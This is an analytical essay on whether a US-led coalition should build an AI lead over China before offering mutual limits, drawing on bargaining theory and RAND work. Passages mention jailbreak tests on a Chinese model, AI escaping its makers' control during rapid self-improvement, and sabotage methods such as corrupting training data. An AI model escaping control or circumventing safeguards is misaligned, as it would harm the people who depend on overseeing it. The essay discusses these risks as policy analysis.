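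Experiments on public opinion give better evidence of cause and effect, although they concern ordinary citizens. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) used three survey experiments in China to test how people react when another country restricts trade with theirs. American protectionism reduced support for trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. This was partly because respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular.

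In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu ran a randomised online experiment in which they reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data. Foreign pressure could therefore help a government that wanted public support for a national AI effort.

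Surveys suggest that Chinese people are angry about American pressure but have not given up on cooperation. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that the public backed retaliation against new export sanctions in a 2026 survey, even if doing so hurt China's economy. Yet the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* finds that people want Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. It also warns that respondents in China may censor themselves.

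None of these studies covered limits on AI, and the Politburo doesn't have to follow public opinion. The results are some evidence that hostile measures reduce support for cooperation, but they can't show how much they reduce it among the few people who would decide.

### What a late deal recovers

A late deal could still be very valuable. Suppose the two governments could have agreed on limits in 2025 but don't until 2029. They are still safer from then on, and China still gets the medicines and economic benefits the coalition promised. If the American lead has grown in the meantime, the coalition may also get stricter inspections than China would have accepted in 2025.

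A deal in 2029 can't undo the risks both countries ran in the previous four years. As an illustration, if racing carried a 0.5% chance each month of an irreversible catastrophe, the total risk would be about 11% over two years and about 21% over four. If the race ends safely, the strategy will look better than it was, because the countries could only sign a deal if they had avoided catastrophe. The monthly risk would probably also rise as the systems became more powerful, making the last months before a decisive lead the most dangerous.

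The two countries would also have lost the chance to stop at a lower level of capability. A freeze in 2024 might have kept AI systems from doing much of the work of building their successors, which by September 2026 was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. Returning to that level later would be far harder than stopping there. Developers have already published the parameters of many powerful models, and nobody can recall the copies. The computing power needed to reach any given level also keeps falling, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres. In practice, a freeze in 2029 would have to allow roughly what both sides had built by then, including the capabilities that had frightened them into signing.

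Verification may become harder for another reason. As long as most Chinese AI runs on American chips, Washington can roughly estimate China's computing power, even allowing for smuggling. If the controls lead Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, the coalition will know less and will need China to accept more intrusive inspections, so an agreement would be harder to reach as well as harder to check.

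### What defenders of the strategy can say

Defenders of the strategy can argue that a willing China loses little by waiting. If it wanted restraint in 2024, it should still want it in 2029, and by then it would receive the benefits too. This argument holds only if the later offer is credible. A willing government that doubts the offer will come, or that the coalition will honour it, has to prepare for being left behind, and those preparations make it less willing to cooperate.

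Waiting for a deal would harm China even if it trusted the coalition. CSIS says the 2022 controls set back several leading Chinese chip companies by years, and Apple cancelled a planned order for memory chips from one of them, YMTC. Waiting would also expose both China and the United States to the risks of the race.

An early offer would not have come from weakness, because the United States and its allies already led in both models and chips. If they had been weaker, China might have dragged out the talks or demanded easier inspections, and an early offer might not have produced a better deal. But a willing China would, by definition, have accepted verified restraint early, so only the exact terms would have been in doubt.

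The claim that a larger lead would win better terms also depends partly on credibility, because pressure gives Beijing a reason to sign only if it believes that signing will end the pressure. Jervis also warns that coercion tends, over time, to convince the other side that it faces an aggressor, and that coercion is likely to fail if the other side can live with deadlock. China can do so as long as it expects its own chips to become good enough.

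A stronger reply is that controls don't rule out talks. All the official talks since 2024 took place with controls in force, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened them. This reply doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the later offer. But it supports only keeping the controls, not delaying an offer, because if Washington can restrict chips and negotiate at the same time, it could have proposed mutual limits in 2024 with every control still in place.

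The reply that China had already hardened its position also doesn't depend on the later offer. CSIS says that by the time Biden took office in 2021, Chinese leaders had decided they could never trust the United States on chips. The administration, by this account, therefore had no reason to worry about provoking them and set out to make their drive for self-sufficiency fail. This seems largely right about chips, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that relaxing the controls would not quickly restore trust.

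The case for waiting to offer China a deal on AI is much weaker if China is already willing to cooperate. Beijing doesn't seem to have committed to a race for AGI, so the coalition may still have time to make an offer before it does. Each year the coalition builds its lead without proposing mutual limits gives Beijing another reason to race.

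## What happens if China was determined to race?

A China that was determined to race could have refused an early offer of restraint, or signed an agreement and then cheated. A refusal would have done the coalition very little harm, as long as it kept building during the talks, and Washington would now know more about Beijing's intentions. Cheating would have been much worse. If the coalition had been eight months ahead and had worked at half speed for a year under the agreement, while China secretly continued at full speed, the lead would have shrunk to two months.

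The entente strategy avoids that loss because the coalition doesn't slow down on the basis of an early promise. This is its main advantage over an early offer if China is determined to race. But building a decisive lead takes years, and the strategy works only if China puts up with falling further behind in the meantime.

### The case for building a lead

Denying chips to China leaves it with less compute and therefore weaker AI, whatever Beijing intends, and doesn't depend on trust or inspections. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. One called the effect of supplying the restricted chips "huge, really huge". The controls may also weaken Chinese officials who favour restraint, but that matters much less if those officials were never going to prevail.

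A lead also gives the coalition time for safety work, and it has no other way to get that time if no agreement will slow China down. If the two sides were level, Anthropic expects that companies would release models without proper testing and that governments would avoid safety rules for fear of losing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives some support for this in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. (The others could just as well be American.)

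China would probably not be more careful if it led. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests measure how easily people can misuse a model. Keeping control of a much more powerful model is a different and harder problem, but the tests give no reason to expect that a determined China would handle it better.

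Some defenders of the strategy would add that the world is safer with one clear leader than with two evenly matched rivals. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that faster progress towards AGI could make conflict less likely, but her argument is about uncertainty rather than who is ahead, so it doesn't directly support them. In the years before AGI arrives, she says, governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or what would provoke them, so they assume the worst. There is less room for a disastrous mistake if that period is short and each side can observe things like test results and the scale of the other's computing. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever gets it first, which is hard to reconcile with the entente strategy.

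Her reasoning does support the narrower claim that a lead everyone can see leaves less doubt about who would win a fight. But her main historical example, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, counts against even this, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout those years. Scholars of international relations also disagree about whether a clear leader is safer. Power transition theorists think war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one, while Kenneth Waltz thought two great powers of similar strength were the safest arrangement because each watches the other closely. The stability argument is therefore the weakest of the three, and the argument from denial is the strongest.

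### Four ways the strategy could end

The coalition hopes that its lead will hold and China will settle. Beijing would then keep the agreement out of self-interest, and the coalition would not have slowed down earlier while China cheated. But if the coalition had offered a deal early and China had refused, it could still have reached the same settlement later. Waiting is therefore better only if China would have accepted the early deal and then broken it.

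Even a very large lead may not get the coalition everything it wants. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AGI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber almost simultaneously, without being able to rehearse. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but American superiority has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and Chinese leaders surely care more about the Party's survival than Americans care about ending its rule. A lead might therefore win limits on dangerous AI, but probably not the broader surrender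 that the 2024 versions of the deal describe.

Fearon's argument also weakens the case for a lead. If AGI would not let America overpower a nuclear-armed China, it would not let China overpower America either. Wrongly trusting China would then do less harm than Amodei fears, though China could still use AI to repress its own people and interfere in other countries.

China might instead stay behind and refuse to settle. The coalition would be protected, but no better off than if it had made an early offer, been refused and kept building. It would also have to stay ahead indefinitely. Jackson (2026) warns in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country can win the sprint to advanced AI and lose the longer contest that follows if its rival is better at withstanding accidents, misuse and disruption. The leader might also lose patience. Karl Mueller, writing about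 deterrence in the RAND collection, notes that a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage.

Building a lead first has its greatest advantage over an early offer if China signs and cheats, because a longer lead gives the coalition more time to find out. Suppose an agreement freezes AI on both sides, but China secretly continues at half its normal speed. It would reach the coalition's level in 16 months if it started eight months behind, but would need four years if it started 24 months behind.

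The coalition could easily lose that advantage, because the June 2026 version of the deal rewards China with chips and chipmaking equipment. If these let the secret programme run at full speed, the four years become two. A coalition worried about cheating should therefore provide medicines and trade first, and chips last or not at all.

The coalition could also fail to secure a lead, leaving the two sides roughly level. In Anthropic's 2028 version of this outcome, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China deploys them faster. Its hackers have got into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the world. The coalition would at least not have slowed down under a deal that China was breaking, but it would face a rival that had spent years preparing for hostility. Offering China chips would also be a weaker incentive, because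 it would still need American ones but would already be getting them through licensed sales, smuggling and overseas data centres.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, expect the gap between the major powers to stay small, but this alarms them less than it does Anthropic. They think a treaty on AI itself is unlikely to work because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. But they argue that the leading states and companies could still agree to make their military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. Even a China determined to race might accept that, since it would not have to stop racing. If they are right, failing to build a lead would be bad for the coalition but would not rule out every useful agreement.

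### Why would China wait?

A government determined to win has reasons to act before it has lost. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if an American project sought a monopoly on superintelligence, China "would not sit idle" until the United States could dictate terms. They point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Mueller thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI would feel the strategic desperation that led Japan to go to war with the United States in 1941.

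China could also be content to wait if it expected to copy whatever the Americans built. Mueller calls this a "fast follower" strategy. Beijing would let American companies find out what works, steal the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would damage the research China was relying on.

Spying on the leading AI companies is probably not very hard. Brundage cites RAND research finding that these companies are years away from reliably stopping a capable state, and notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

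Espionage shortens the coalition's lead and may prevent it from ever becoming decisive, so the coalition has strong reason to secure its laboratories, stop distillation and close off overseas data centres. But if these measures succeed, a determined China can no longer expect to catch up by copying, so it has less reason to wait and sabotage becomes more attractive. The laboratories still need guarding, because terrorists and criminals could steal from them too, but the coalition should expect more attempts at sabotage as its security improves.

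Beijing could also pressure Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. A blockade would leave existing data centres running, but the coalition would lose much of its supply of new chips. At present China would suffer too, because most of its AI also runs on American-designed chips. But if export controls lead Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, China will have less to lose from a blockade, and the controls may slowly remove one of its reasons for restraint.

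Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. This would help in the long run, but new factories take years to build. Chinese leaders would see their leverage over Taiwan's chips declining and might decide to use it while they still could. But a war over Taiwan would do China enormous damage, and its leaders have many reasons unrelated to AI to avoid one.

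### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already stop each other from bidding for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they have a reason to disable the project before it finishes. If every government knows this, none of them should start, even without a treaty.

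The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly severe attacks.

| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and learn where and how they train their models |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data or make chips fail, so that the finished model disappoints |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or shut down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
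| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Protecting a project against all of this would be extremely difficult. The authors estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could get in. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also think the threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections of the other.

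Hendrycks and colleagues accept an American lead. They support export controls, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they want the United States to stay competitive. But they object to a lead so large that China's survival would depend on American goodwill, which is close to the lead the entente strategy needs for its final bargain. If they are right, China would sabotage the effort before the coalition could make its later offer.

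Sabotage is an unreliable basis for peace, however. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that each country would struggle to see what the other was doing, so it could miss a real breakthrough or attack after mistaking ordinary work for a threat. A well-hidden attack would make this worse, since the victim might not know whether an enemy had corrupted its model or its own engineers had made a mistake.

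The threat of retaliation may also fail to deter whichever side is behind. Mueller compares this to chess, citing Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). The losing side would gladly trade its rook for the other side's queen. If China sabotaged the best American project and America did the same in return, China would have lost the weaker project. To deter China, Washington would have to threaten something worse than sabotage in kind, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would risk a wider war over a damaged training run.

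*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The American industry is also a hard target because, as Mueller notes, it is large, diverse and spread across many private companies. China's is more centrally controlled, so a few attacks might do it more harm. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

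Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A resilient industry gives China less to gain from attacking, but it doesn't make falling behind any more acceptable to China.

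These objections weaken the claim that threats of sabotage would produce a stable stalemate. They do much less to weaken the prediction that China would try to interfere with a bid for dominance. That prediction alone is a problem for the entente strategy, because a lead of several years gives a determined rival that long to attack it.

### A lead that Beijing can see

If China is determined to win the race, it will accept a deal only when it believes it is likely to lose. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to China, losing is worth nothing, and the coalition's deal is worth 20. China should then keep racing unless it thinks its chance of winning is below 20%. If the true chance is 5% but China believes it is 30%, it will refuse the deal, however large the coalition's lead is. The coalition therefore has to show China the size of its lead.

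When the coalition shows its lead, racing looks hopeless to China, but China might attack rather than settle. Suppose that, to Beijing, losing the race is worth 0, winning is worth 100, the deal is worth 20, and sabotage or a move against Taiwan is worth 10 after allowing for the risk of war. If the deal is available, China prefers it to attacking. If it isn't, China should attack once it puts its chance of winning the race below 10%. A coalition that displays its lead before saying what it will offer therefore gives Beijing evidence that China is losing and no better option than attack. And if Chinese leaders don't believe the coalition will keep its promises, the deal is worth less than 20 to them, and attacking may look better even after the offer is made.

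Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military capabilities while the country leads and its rival feels insecure. The last stage of the entente strategy requires nearly the opposite, since Beijing has to be sure that it can't win. The government also has limited control over the message. Mueller points out that AI companies have much more influence on public expectations and strong reasons to make their technology sound revolutionary, because this attracts investors.

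Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows that a lead can be visible in at least one field, hacking. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". But this was one analyst's view of one capability. A convincing demonstration of an attack can also make the attack useless, because a country that learns how it works can repair the flaw. The coalition would have to reveal enough to persuade China's leaders without showing them how to defend themselves.

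Vaynman and Volpe expect considerable doubt about how large any temporary lead is and how long it will last, and they think this doubt discourages governments from drastic action. The same doubt would keep a determined China from conceding. If the coalition removes that doubt, Beijing has more reason to settle but also more reason to attack. Kreps's preference for openness would help only if China learned from it that the coalition was restrained as well as strong.

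### Winning without control

Beating a determined China does the coalition little good if it can't control the AI it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen once AI takes over AI research. A developer could make 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed and let them design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues think anyone who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10% because losing the race seems worse.

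The danger is greatest when China is determined to race, because that is when haste seems most justified. The Manhattan Trap, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, according to a summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. A coalition facing a determined China can't remove these risks by agreement, but it can still choose how fast to develop AI.

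Even if China is determined to race, going as fast as possible can be a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that sprinting gives the coalition a 90% chance of finishing first but only a 50% chance of controlling the result, while working more carefully gives it a 60% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of control. It then wins with its AI under control 45% of the time if it sprints and 48% if it takes care. Care is slightly better even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control. If care raised the chance of control only to 70%, sprinting would be better. The right speed therefore depends not only on China's intentions but also on how much safer a slower pace would make the coalition's AI, which nobody can yet measure well.

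## Would the coalition still make the offer once ahead?

Under the entente strategy, the coalition asks China to wait for a deal that the coalition will have less reason to make later. While the race is close, the coalition needs an agreement and would make substantial concessions to get one. Once it is far ahead, it can get most of what it wants without China's consent, and may then offer worse terms than it promised, or no deal at all.

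This can happen even if everyone who made the promise was sincere. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why. Fighting is costly, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer, yet governments that understand each other perfectly sometimes fail to reach one. One reason Fearon gives is the commitment problem. When power is shifting, the rising side can't bind itself to keep today's terms, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce them.

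Russia was the rising state before 1914, and German leaders feared its growing army. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one, whatever it had intended earlier.

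In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Chinese leaders could likewise believe that America will never start a war and still fear the terms it could dictate with a decisive lead.

### How the promise breaks

Suppose the coalition and China are competing for a prize worth 1, which stands for control over the uses of powerful AI. Either side can contest the prize by racing flat out, by sabotage or by force. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. If the coalition wins with probability *p*, contesting is worth *p* − 0.1 to the coalition and (1 − *p*) − 0.1 to China. The coalition won't accept a deal that is worth less to it than contesting, so it will concede at most 1 − (*p* − 0.1).

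| Coalition's chance of winning | Coalition's value from contesting | Most it would concede to China | China's value from contesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the coalition's chance of winning is 60%, any deal that gives China between 0.3 and 0.5 suits both sides. Suppose the coalition promises 0.4. Once its chance reaches 90%, it would keep 0.6 under the promise but could gain 0.8 by contesting, so it breaks the promise and concedes at most 0.2. China can predict this, so it has reason to contest immediately, which is worth 0.3 to it, rather than wait for at most 0.2. This is true even of a willing China that would have accepted 0.4 if anyone could have enforced the deal.

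More generally, suppose the coalition's chance of winning rises from *p* to *p* + *Δ* and each side loses *c* in a contest. China gets 1 − *p* − *c* by contesting now and at most 1 − *p* − *Δ* + *c* by waiting. It does better by contesting now whenever the shift in power, *Δ*, exceeds the two sides' combined losses from a contest, 2*c*. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, coups and long civil wars. In its version, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure on its own.

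A moderate lead does less damage than a decisive one. If the coalition's chance rises only to 75%, it will still break a promise of 0.4, but it would concede up to 0.35, so China can reasonably wait. The central problem for the entente strategy is therefore that by the time the lead is decisive enough to give China much reason to accept the coalition's terms, the coalition has little reason to offer good ones. Anthropic itself argues for a lead because it would bring democracies "favorable terms", which presumably means conceding less.

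The example simplifies by treating each side as a single decision-maker, assuming that they agree on the odds, and letting one contest settle everything. Above all, it assumes that the coalition transfers nothing to China before the shift. In Powell's model, the two sides divide benefits in every period, so the side that expects to grow stronger can compensate its rival in advance.

Suppose a quarter of the prize becomes available before the shift, and the costs of a later contest shrink in proportion to what remains. If the coalition gives China 60% of that quarter and 20% of the rest, China gets 0.3 of the prize, just enough to match what it could get by contesting. If only an eighth of the prize comes early, China needs all of that eighth, along with 20% of the rest, to reach 0.3, and if less than an eighth comes early, no division would give China that much.

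The rising side can also hand over some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. In AI, this would mean sharing compute with China as the coalition's lead grew, whereas Amodei's original plan would restrict China's access to compute.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. A war game cited in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives this some support, since the countries that are behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. But players in a game don't suffer the losses of a real war. Fearon himself thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Germany much more willing to risk war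 in 1914, but that it probably did not cause the war by itself. Similarly, the model shows that China would have a reason to act early, but not that this reason would outweigh all the others.

### What China could still do to the coalition

China's ability to hurt the coalition is probably the most dependable reason for the coalition to stay generous, because it doesn't rely on anyone's good intentions. If a contest did 0.3 of damage to each side instead of 0.1, a coalition with a 90% chance of winning could expect to gain only 0.6 from contesting, so it would concede up to 0.4, the amount it had promised. Sabotage, a war over Taiwan or nuclear retaliation could all do that much damage. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

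In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't end the threat of nuclear retaliation, which gives some reason to doubt that his earlier model applies here in its worst form. If he is right, an all-out contest will remain very destructive, and power will shift less than the advocates of racing expect. He adds that cyberattacks could make both sides more cautious, because commanders can't tell whether an enemy has already got into the systems they depend on.

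But a nuclear threat is believable only when a country's most vital interests are at stake. Beijing could plausibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion or the overthrow of the Party, but not to obtain chips or a share of new medicines. Fear of retaliation would therefore give the coalition a much stronger reason to keep a promise of non-interference than a promise to share the benefits of AI.

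China could credibly threaten sabotage in a wider range of disputes, since it could damage a data centre without risking its own destruction. But the coalition would use its lead to protect its laboratories and find flaws in its software, so this threat would probably weaken as the lead grew. Fear can also make the side that is ahead less generous. Powell points out that a state may choose to fight if deterring a rival forever would be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. A coalition tired of guarding its data centres and paying to stay ahead might try to defeat China instead of offering it a deal.

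Once ahead, the coalition would still want China's help against terrorists. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological, chemical or perhaps radiological weapons. He thinks Washington and Beijing could have a common interest in preventing this, though the same AI has so many peaceful uses that cooperation would be extremely difficult. Cooperation would be needed even with an American lead, because a single dangerous model published in China could help people anywhere make these weapons. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons is therefore one of the offers the coalition would be most likely to make.

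### Fear of its own AI

The leader might also hold back because it fears losing control of what it is building. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous even for the state that wins it.

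They give three reasons. First, a rival that understands what is coming may attack before the project finishes. Second, an AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give anyone a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to find new ways of controlling it. Third, even if the makers keep control, the few people who run the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

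Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would rather hold back together than win alone, as in the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will too, and even imperfect verification could give it that much confidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

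The payoff for racing alone mostly determines whether this reasoning would restrain a coalition that was far ahead. A value of 2 makes sense if the leader takes all three dangers seriously. But a government that had protected its data centres, and believed it knew how to control its AI, would value winning alone much more. If it put the value at 12, it would race even if it was certain that China was holding back.

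In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

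Fear of losing control of AI gives the leader a reason to seek an agreement with China, but only until it solves the problem or wrongly thinks it has. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. A government that also saw AI as obedient would feel little need for an agreement. If the coalition discovered late in the race that it could not control more powerful systems, it would badly need China to stop development too, but it would have spent years giving China reasons to refuse.

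Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to achieve more than it could if the coalition were far ahead. In their game, a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to leave an agreement that the other is keeping, so each only needs to check that the other is complying. In Fearon's model, the stronger side wants to leave even when the weaker side is complying. Inspectors would then tell China that the coalition had broken the agreement, when it might be too late for China to respond. Fearon also doubts that two governments would often be stuck in a Stag Hunt, because they should be able to solve the problem by talking if it were only one of coordination.

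### Could the coalition afford to be generous?

If powerful AI makes the coalition enormously rich, the coalition might lose very little by sharing some of the gains. This argument is quite convincing for medicine. Once researchers have found a cure, letting Chinese hospitals use it takes almost nothing away from patients elsewhere, and the coalition could probably sell it at a profit. A promise to share new medicines is therefore easy to keep, but it would give China little security.

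Military power is different because one side's gain is largely the other's loss. The coalition can't share "robust military superiority" with China and still have it. A larger prize also makes a contest more tempting. If the prize were worth 10 and each side still lost 0.1 by contesting it, a coalition with a 90% chance of winning would concede at most 1.1, or 11% of the prize, compared with 20% when the prize was worth 1.

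Chips can help produce medicines and growth, but they can also help China catch up, which makes them hard to give away. Fearon describes a similar difficulty between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Even a coalition that sincerely wanted to be generous could have the same worry about chips, since China can't credibly promise not to use them to strengthen its position and then demand better terms.

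Miles Brundage suggests in the RAND collection that countries could receive access to advanced chips if they met agreed safety standards. Exporters might be able to switch off the chips remotely if a country broke the rules. This would make it safer for the coalition to supply China, but China would be receiving chips that the coalition could disable whenever it liked.

Democratic values might also persuade the coalition to keep its word. Leaders do sometimes make offers from strength. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Amodei's wish to help people living under autocracies seems sincere, but it could also be a reason to break a promise to Beijing. If the coalition came to believe it could free more than a billion people from repression, many of its citizens would think it wrong to leave the Communist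 Party alone merely because an earlier government had agreed to.

Winning the race could also weaken the institutions that make a democracy's promises credible. Katzke and Futerman expect a government in a race to develop superintelligence quickly, secretly and without public input. Voters and courts might then have little influence over the people who control the system, and China would have to rely on the honesty of a few individuals. This danger is greatest if the AI is powerful enough to make the lead decisive.

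### Presidents, Congress and companies

The people who make the promise may no longer be in office when it has to be kept. Anthropic hopes for a large lead by 2028, which is an election year. The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third election, so a different president would almost certainly have to make the offer or decide how to honour it. That president would have just been elected by voters who had heard for years how important it was to beat China. Proposing to share the benefits of the lead with China might be very unpopular.

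Congress makes it easier to withhold things from China than to promise them. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. A president can make many agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually cancel them. A later Congress could repeal even a promise made by law, and Powell counts "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons why promises fail. But if the export-control bills that Amodei supports passed, they would bind every president until Congress repealed them.

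The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows what can happen to American promises after a rival declines. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, when they were roughly equal in nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker. This was legal because the treaty let either side leave with six months' notice. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's efforts to develop weapons that missile defences can't stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

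This fits the commitment problem, though not perfectly. The official American reason for withdrawing was the danger from missiles held by smaller hostile states, and the treaty had survived about ten years after the Soviet collapse. So a promise can last for some time after the balance of power changes. But a ten-year delay would be little comfort if AI were transforming military power within one or two years.

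American companies would support some parts of an offer and oppose others. Nvidia would gain from selling its best chips to China, but American AI developers would face stronger Chinese competition. Both would probably lose from a ceiling on AI capabilities, which could reduce demand for new models and the chips to train them. The easiest deal to get through Washington might therefore be one that lets China buy more chips without limiting anyone's AI, and such a deal would do very little for safety.

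The companies might not resist every rule. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that firms could profit from standards that distinguish military from civilian AI. Governments might pay more for compliant systems, help cover compliance costs and keep other suppliers out of valuable markets. But unlike a slowdown, these standards would let companies keep building and selling more powerful models.

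In principle, the government could compensate companies that lost money from a deal. But Powell explains that this kind of bargain can fail inside a country too, because rival groups can't always commit to a future division of the gains, even when the country as a whole would benefit. An AI company might doubt that a later Congress would keep paying it, and lobby against the deal from the start.

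### What the allies would want

Some allies would press Washington to make the offer. Japan and South Korea have good reason to want a settlement, because they are close enough to China that a war over Taiwan could do them terrible harm. Other members might fear that if the coalition broke its promise to China, it could break its promises to them. But Amodei's plan brings in most of the world before the last adversaries settle. By then the coalition would have few countries left to attract, so it would have less need for a reputation for generosity.

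The allies also face a commitment problem. The United States depends on their chip companies, and under the strategy it promises the allies protection and a share of the benefits. If it later learned to make everything at home, or if AI made it much less dependent on allied armies, it could offer them less. The allies therefore probably have the most influence over an offer to China now, while the United States still needs them. If they wait until the lead is decisive to ask for generous terms, the United States may be able to refuse.

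The coalition's members would also disagree about what to ask for. Taiwan would worry that Washington might bargain away its security. Countries that export chipmaking equipment would want their Chinese customers back, while those that buy scarce chips might not want to share them with such a large newcomer. Members that had changed their laws to meet the coalition's standards would resent China receiving the same benefits on easier terms. Any member could block the offer if it required unanimous agreement. If Washington decided alone, its allies could do little to make it keep its word.

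## Why should China believe the offer?

To wait for the coalition's later offer, Chinese leaders would have to believe that it will come, that the coalition will keep to its terms, and that accepting it won't end Communist Party rule. If they gave each of these a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, they would see only about a 34% chance (0.7³) that waiting would pay off.

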